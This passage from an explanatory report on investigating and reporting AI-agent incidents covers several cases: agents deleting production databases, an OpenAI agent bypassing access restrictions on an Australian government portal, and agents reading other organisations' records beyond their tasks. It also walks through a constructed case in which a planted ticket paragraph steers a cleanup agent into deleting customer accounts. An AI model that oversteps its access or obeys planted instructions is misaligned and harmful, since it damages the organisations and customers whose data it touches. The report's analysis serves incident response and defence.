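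The wrong label would also misdirect responders. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which maps VERIS to ATT&CK, links Valid Accounts to hacking with stolen credentials and to backdoors. A team that read the deletion that way would reset the engineer's password and search for an intruder, and might leave the ticket and the setting unchanged. ATT&CK has no equivalent of VERIS's "Error" label because, according to the Center's *VERIS Methodology*, it doesn't cover unintentional mistakes.

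AI agents have begun to appear in ATT&CK, mainly as attackers' tools. One example under Valid Accounts is a breach of Mexican government systems in which the attacker told Claude Code to log in with compromised credentials. The version released on 13 October 2026 adds "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). These additions cover more attacks, but an agent that misjudges its own employer's request still isn't an adversary.

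The VERIS maintainers are considering a more useful change for version 2.0, which would let it record the order of events, according to the project page. An analyst could then enter the changed setting, the planted paragraph and the deletion as a sequence.

A 2026 revision by Cisco, which sells security products, comes closer to the distinction an investigator needs. *Evolving With Agentic Risk* uses "goal hijacking" for an agent under outside direction and adds "agentic autonomy failures" for one that diverges without an identifiable outside instruction. The planted ticket would be goal hijacking, and the agent's own reading would be an autonomy failure. Neither category fits the wrong setting, because in that case the agent did what the engineer asked on the database it was given. The new category also depends on what the company recorded. If it hadn't stored the ticket, nobody could have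 identified the outside instruction, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the agent had diverged by itself.

### AWS and PocketOS in two public databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect incidents largely from news reports, and both have entries on the AWS interruption and the PocketOS deletion.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) describes the AWS interruption and includes both the claim against Kiro and Amazon's reply that the cause was user error. But the entry's machine-generated classification gives the main cause as "AI" and the intent as "unintentional". The cause field is defined as the entity "presented as the main cause", and Amazon and the newspaper's sources named different causes. The entry also lists AWS Cost Explorer, the service that went down, among the AI systems allegedly involved.

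The AI Incident Database gives *Incident 1469*, on PocketOS, the same classification as the Kiro incident, including "lack of capability or robustness", even though an AWS engineer may have approved Kiro's plan and nobody at PocketOS had asked for a deletion. The PocketOS entry lists Cursor, its maker Anysphere, and Anthropic as the alleged developers, and PocketOS and Crane as the deployers. Crane also blamed Railway, but the entry includes only Railway's API, which it lists under AI systems.

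The OECD's AI-generated summaries go further. *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes" in at least two outages and that its "malfunction" disrupted critical infrastructure. But AWS's controls had allowed the change, Amazon denies the second outage, and the affected service was a tool for tracking spending. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* attributes the deletion to the agent misinterpreting a routine task. That may be right, but the main evidence for it is the agent's own explanation. The same entry reports "significant data loss" without mentioning the recovery, and lists real estate as an affected industry, presumably because the software that generated it misidentified what PocketOS's customers rent out.

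The OECD's definition of an AI incident covers harm that results from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, so the monitor could include both events without finding a malfunction. The deletion case would also meet the definition if the lost accounts count as harm to property. If newspapers covered the deletion on the first day, both databases would probably record it as an unintended failure by an AI, and the entry might stay that way after the company had found the ticket.

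Databases like these are good for finding incidents and seeing roughly what kinds get into the news. The OECD warns that the information in its monitor doesn't represent the organisation's official views. A count of the entries with the cause "AI" would be a count of the press reports that software had classified that way.

### What an agent report needs

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that incident databases lack the evidence needed to identify causes. Its example is EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract confidential data. Public notices described what could happen, but they didn't include enough about Copilot's inputs and design for outsiders to establish why it followed the email's instructions.

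They sort possible causes into three groups. System factors are the developer's choices, such as training, standing instructions and the code around the model. Contextual factors are specific to the job, such as a vague request, excessive access or planted text. Cognitive errors are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out a step; the term doesn't imply a human-like mind. One incident can have causes in all three groups. In the deletion case, the planted paragraph would be a contextual factor, weak filtering of tickets would be a system factor, and treating a stranger's text as an instruction would be the agent's cognitive error. A different party could fix each of these.

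To test these possibilities, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Ezell and colleagues divide this material according to its sensitivity:

| Material | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted or non-sensitive parts | All inputs and outputs, with times and session identifiers |
| System | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training methods, test results and a log of changes |
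| Tools | Name, version, possible actions and whether access requires a credential | Calls and errors, the tool's state before and after, and how the agent got access |

The last row needs to be changed for incidents in which the harm was done through valid access. A report that followed it could state that the database requires a token but omit that the agent used the engineer's token. The report itself should explain how the agent got access, referring to "an employee's token" if the engineer's name is too sensitive to include.

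Ezell and colleagues also admit that there is no secure, dedicated system for sharing the confidential part, and that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from writing things down. A company's lawyers may well prefer a form that records the cause in a single word.

### A model report for the deletion case

The constructed report below describes the version of the case with both a planted paragraph and a changed setting. The company writes it after running its replays, on 17 September 2026, two days after the deletion.

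| Status | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | At 14:02 UTC on 15 September, 3,000 accounts disappeared from the live database, 1,200 of them live customers' | Database log and customer list |
| Observed | `account-cleanup-agent`, release 3.1, sent the deletions with an employee's valid token | Database log matched to agent trace |
| Observed | The employee had written "Remove the inactive test accounts"; the company's rules required no approval and nobody gave any | Agent trace and deletion rule version 7 |
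| Observed | Beforehand, the agent read a ticket in which an outsider called for deleting every account with no login for 180 days | Stored ticket and agent trace |
| Observed | The day before, a colleague had changed the agent's database address from the test copy to the live database | Settings history |
| Inferred | The outsider's paragraph probably led the agent to search by login date | Attempted deletion of customers in 17 of 20 replays with the paragraph and 1 of 20 without it |
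| Inferred | No customer would have lost an account if the address had not changed | No attempts in 40 replays on the test copy |
| Unknown | Who the outsider is and what he wanted | The ticket system did not verify his name |
| Unknown | Whether someone told the colleague to change the address | Interview planned |
| Unknown | Whether the agent would have chosen 180 days by itself in the original run | Replays can only estimate this |

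The report doesn't state an overall cause, and it mentions the employee only where there is evidence of her involvement. If the company later found that the colleague had followed written instructions, it could move that line from unknown to observed without withdrawing anything. In a version written on the first afternoon, both inferences would have started as unknowns because there were no replays to cite yet.

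### Which legal duties apply

The laws most likely to apply have different reporting thresholds. Whether an incident must be reported depends more on the kind of harm and organisation than on whether the credential was valid.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | In practice, 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products |
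| GDPR, Articles 33 and 34 | The organisation that controls the personal data | A security breach that leads to loss, destruction or disclosure of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible; affected people without undue delay if the risk is high | 25 May 2018 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control that causes death or injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 1 January 2026 |
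| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Broadly similar incidents, after amendments in 2026 | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the one most likely to apply to the deletion if some of the customers are individuals in the EU. Its definition of a breach includes accidental destruction and loss, so the company couldn't avoid the duty to report by showing that the token was valid and nobody had broken in. The company might not have to report the breach if it restored the accounts so quickly that the customers faced no real risk, but it would still have to document the breach internally. If the first customer complained at four o'clock on 15 September, the company would have until about four o'clock on 18 September to report. The notice must describe the nature of the breach, its likely consequences and the company's response. It doesn't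 have to give a final cause, and the company can supply details in stages.

American breach laws are less likely to apply, because they generally concern people who obtain personal information. California's law, for example, covers "unauthorized acquisition" of data, and nobody acquires data when it is deleted. If the agent had emailed the customer list to a stranger, the company would probably have had to notify the customers. The law also exempts information that an "employee or agent" of the business acquires in good faith for its purposes. The legislature presumably had human agents in mind, but a company could try to argue that the word covers software.

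Article 73 probably wouldn't apply to the deletion, since the cleanup agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. The developer of a high-risk system would have to report a serious incident once it had established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It could send an incomplete report first. Until it had informed the authorities, it couldn't alter the system in a way that might affect a later investigation, so a developer that wanted to fix an agent quickly would have to preserve the faulty version. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues note that the third draft of the EU's code for those providers asked for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable", which would let providers acknowledge what they couldn't establish.

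SB 53 and the RAISE Act are even less likely to apply. The engineer's company isn't a frontier developer, and SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The $1.2 million loss supposed for the deletion case is about one eight-hundredth of that damage threshold. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. These two laws would therefore not necessarily require anyone to tell either state about an ordinary agent that deleted a company's records.

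### When the victim hears from the AI developer

Sometimes an organisation doesn't know that an agent has accessed its data. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines bypassed access restrictions on an Australian government portal and read non-public files, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health scheme, received notice on 10 September, 84 days later. The published dates don't show when in that period OpenAI noticed the access.

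For 84 days, the agency could neither assess what the agent had read nor warn anyone affected. Evidence can also be lost during such a delay. If an organisation kept detailed access logs for 30 days, the logs of this access would have been deleted 54 days before the notice arrived. The developer's records may not last much longer. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic, for example, stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025. A reporting deadline that starts when the victim becomes aware of the incident doesn't shorten this delay. A European agency in the same position could have notified its regulator on 13 September, 87 days after the access, and still met the GDPR's 72-hour limit.

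India's computer emergency response team, CERT-In, described similar events in an advisory of 15 October 2026. Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else* reports that unnamed AI developers were using agents for research and evaluation when the agents went beyond their tasks and read real organisations' business records, including personal data. None of those organisations detected the access, and they learned of it only from the developers, who had found it in internal reviews. CERT-In recommends blocking outgoing connections by default during research and evaluation, using invented targets and credentials, stopping an agent automatically when it touches an unapproved system, and notifying the owner quickly.

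In both disclosures, the agents read organisations' records without their consent. In the deletion case, by contrast, the company had deployed the agent and given it a task. The logs may still look alike, since the weaknesses involved included exposed credentials and overly broad cloud permissions, according to CERT-In.

An opinion piece in Eurasia Review proposes that a developer's notice identify the system reached, the approximate time, the kinds of data or operations involved, the credential or other means of access, the steps taken to stop the agent and the evidence preserved. It also proposes that the notice separate established findings from uncertainties. This is a sensible minimum, but the developer should give exact times and network addresses where it has them. If the credential belonged to an employee who also used it that day, the victim might not be able to tell her requests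 from the agent's with only an approximate time.
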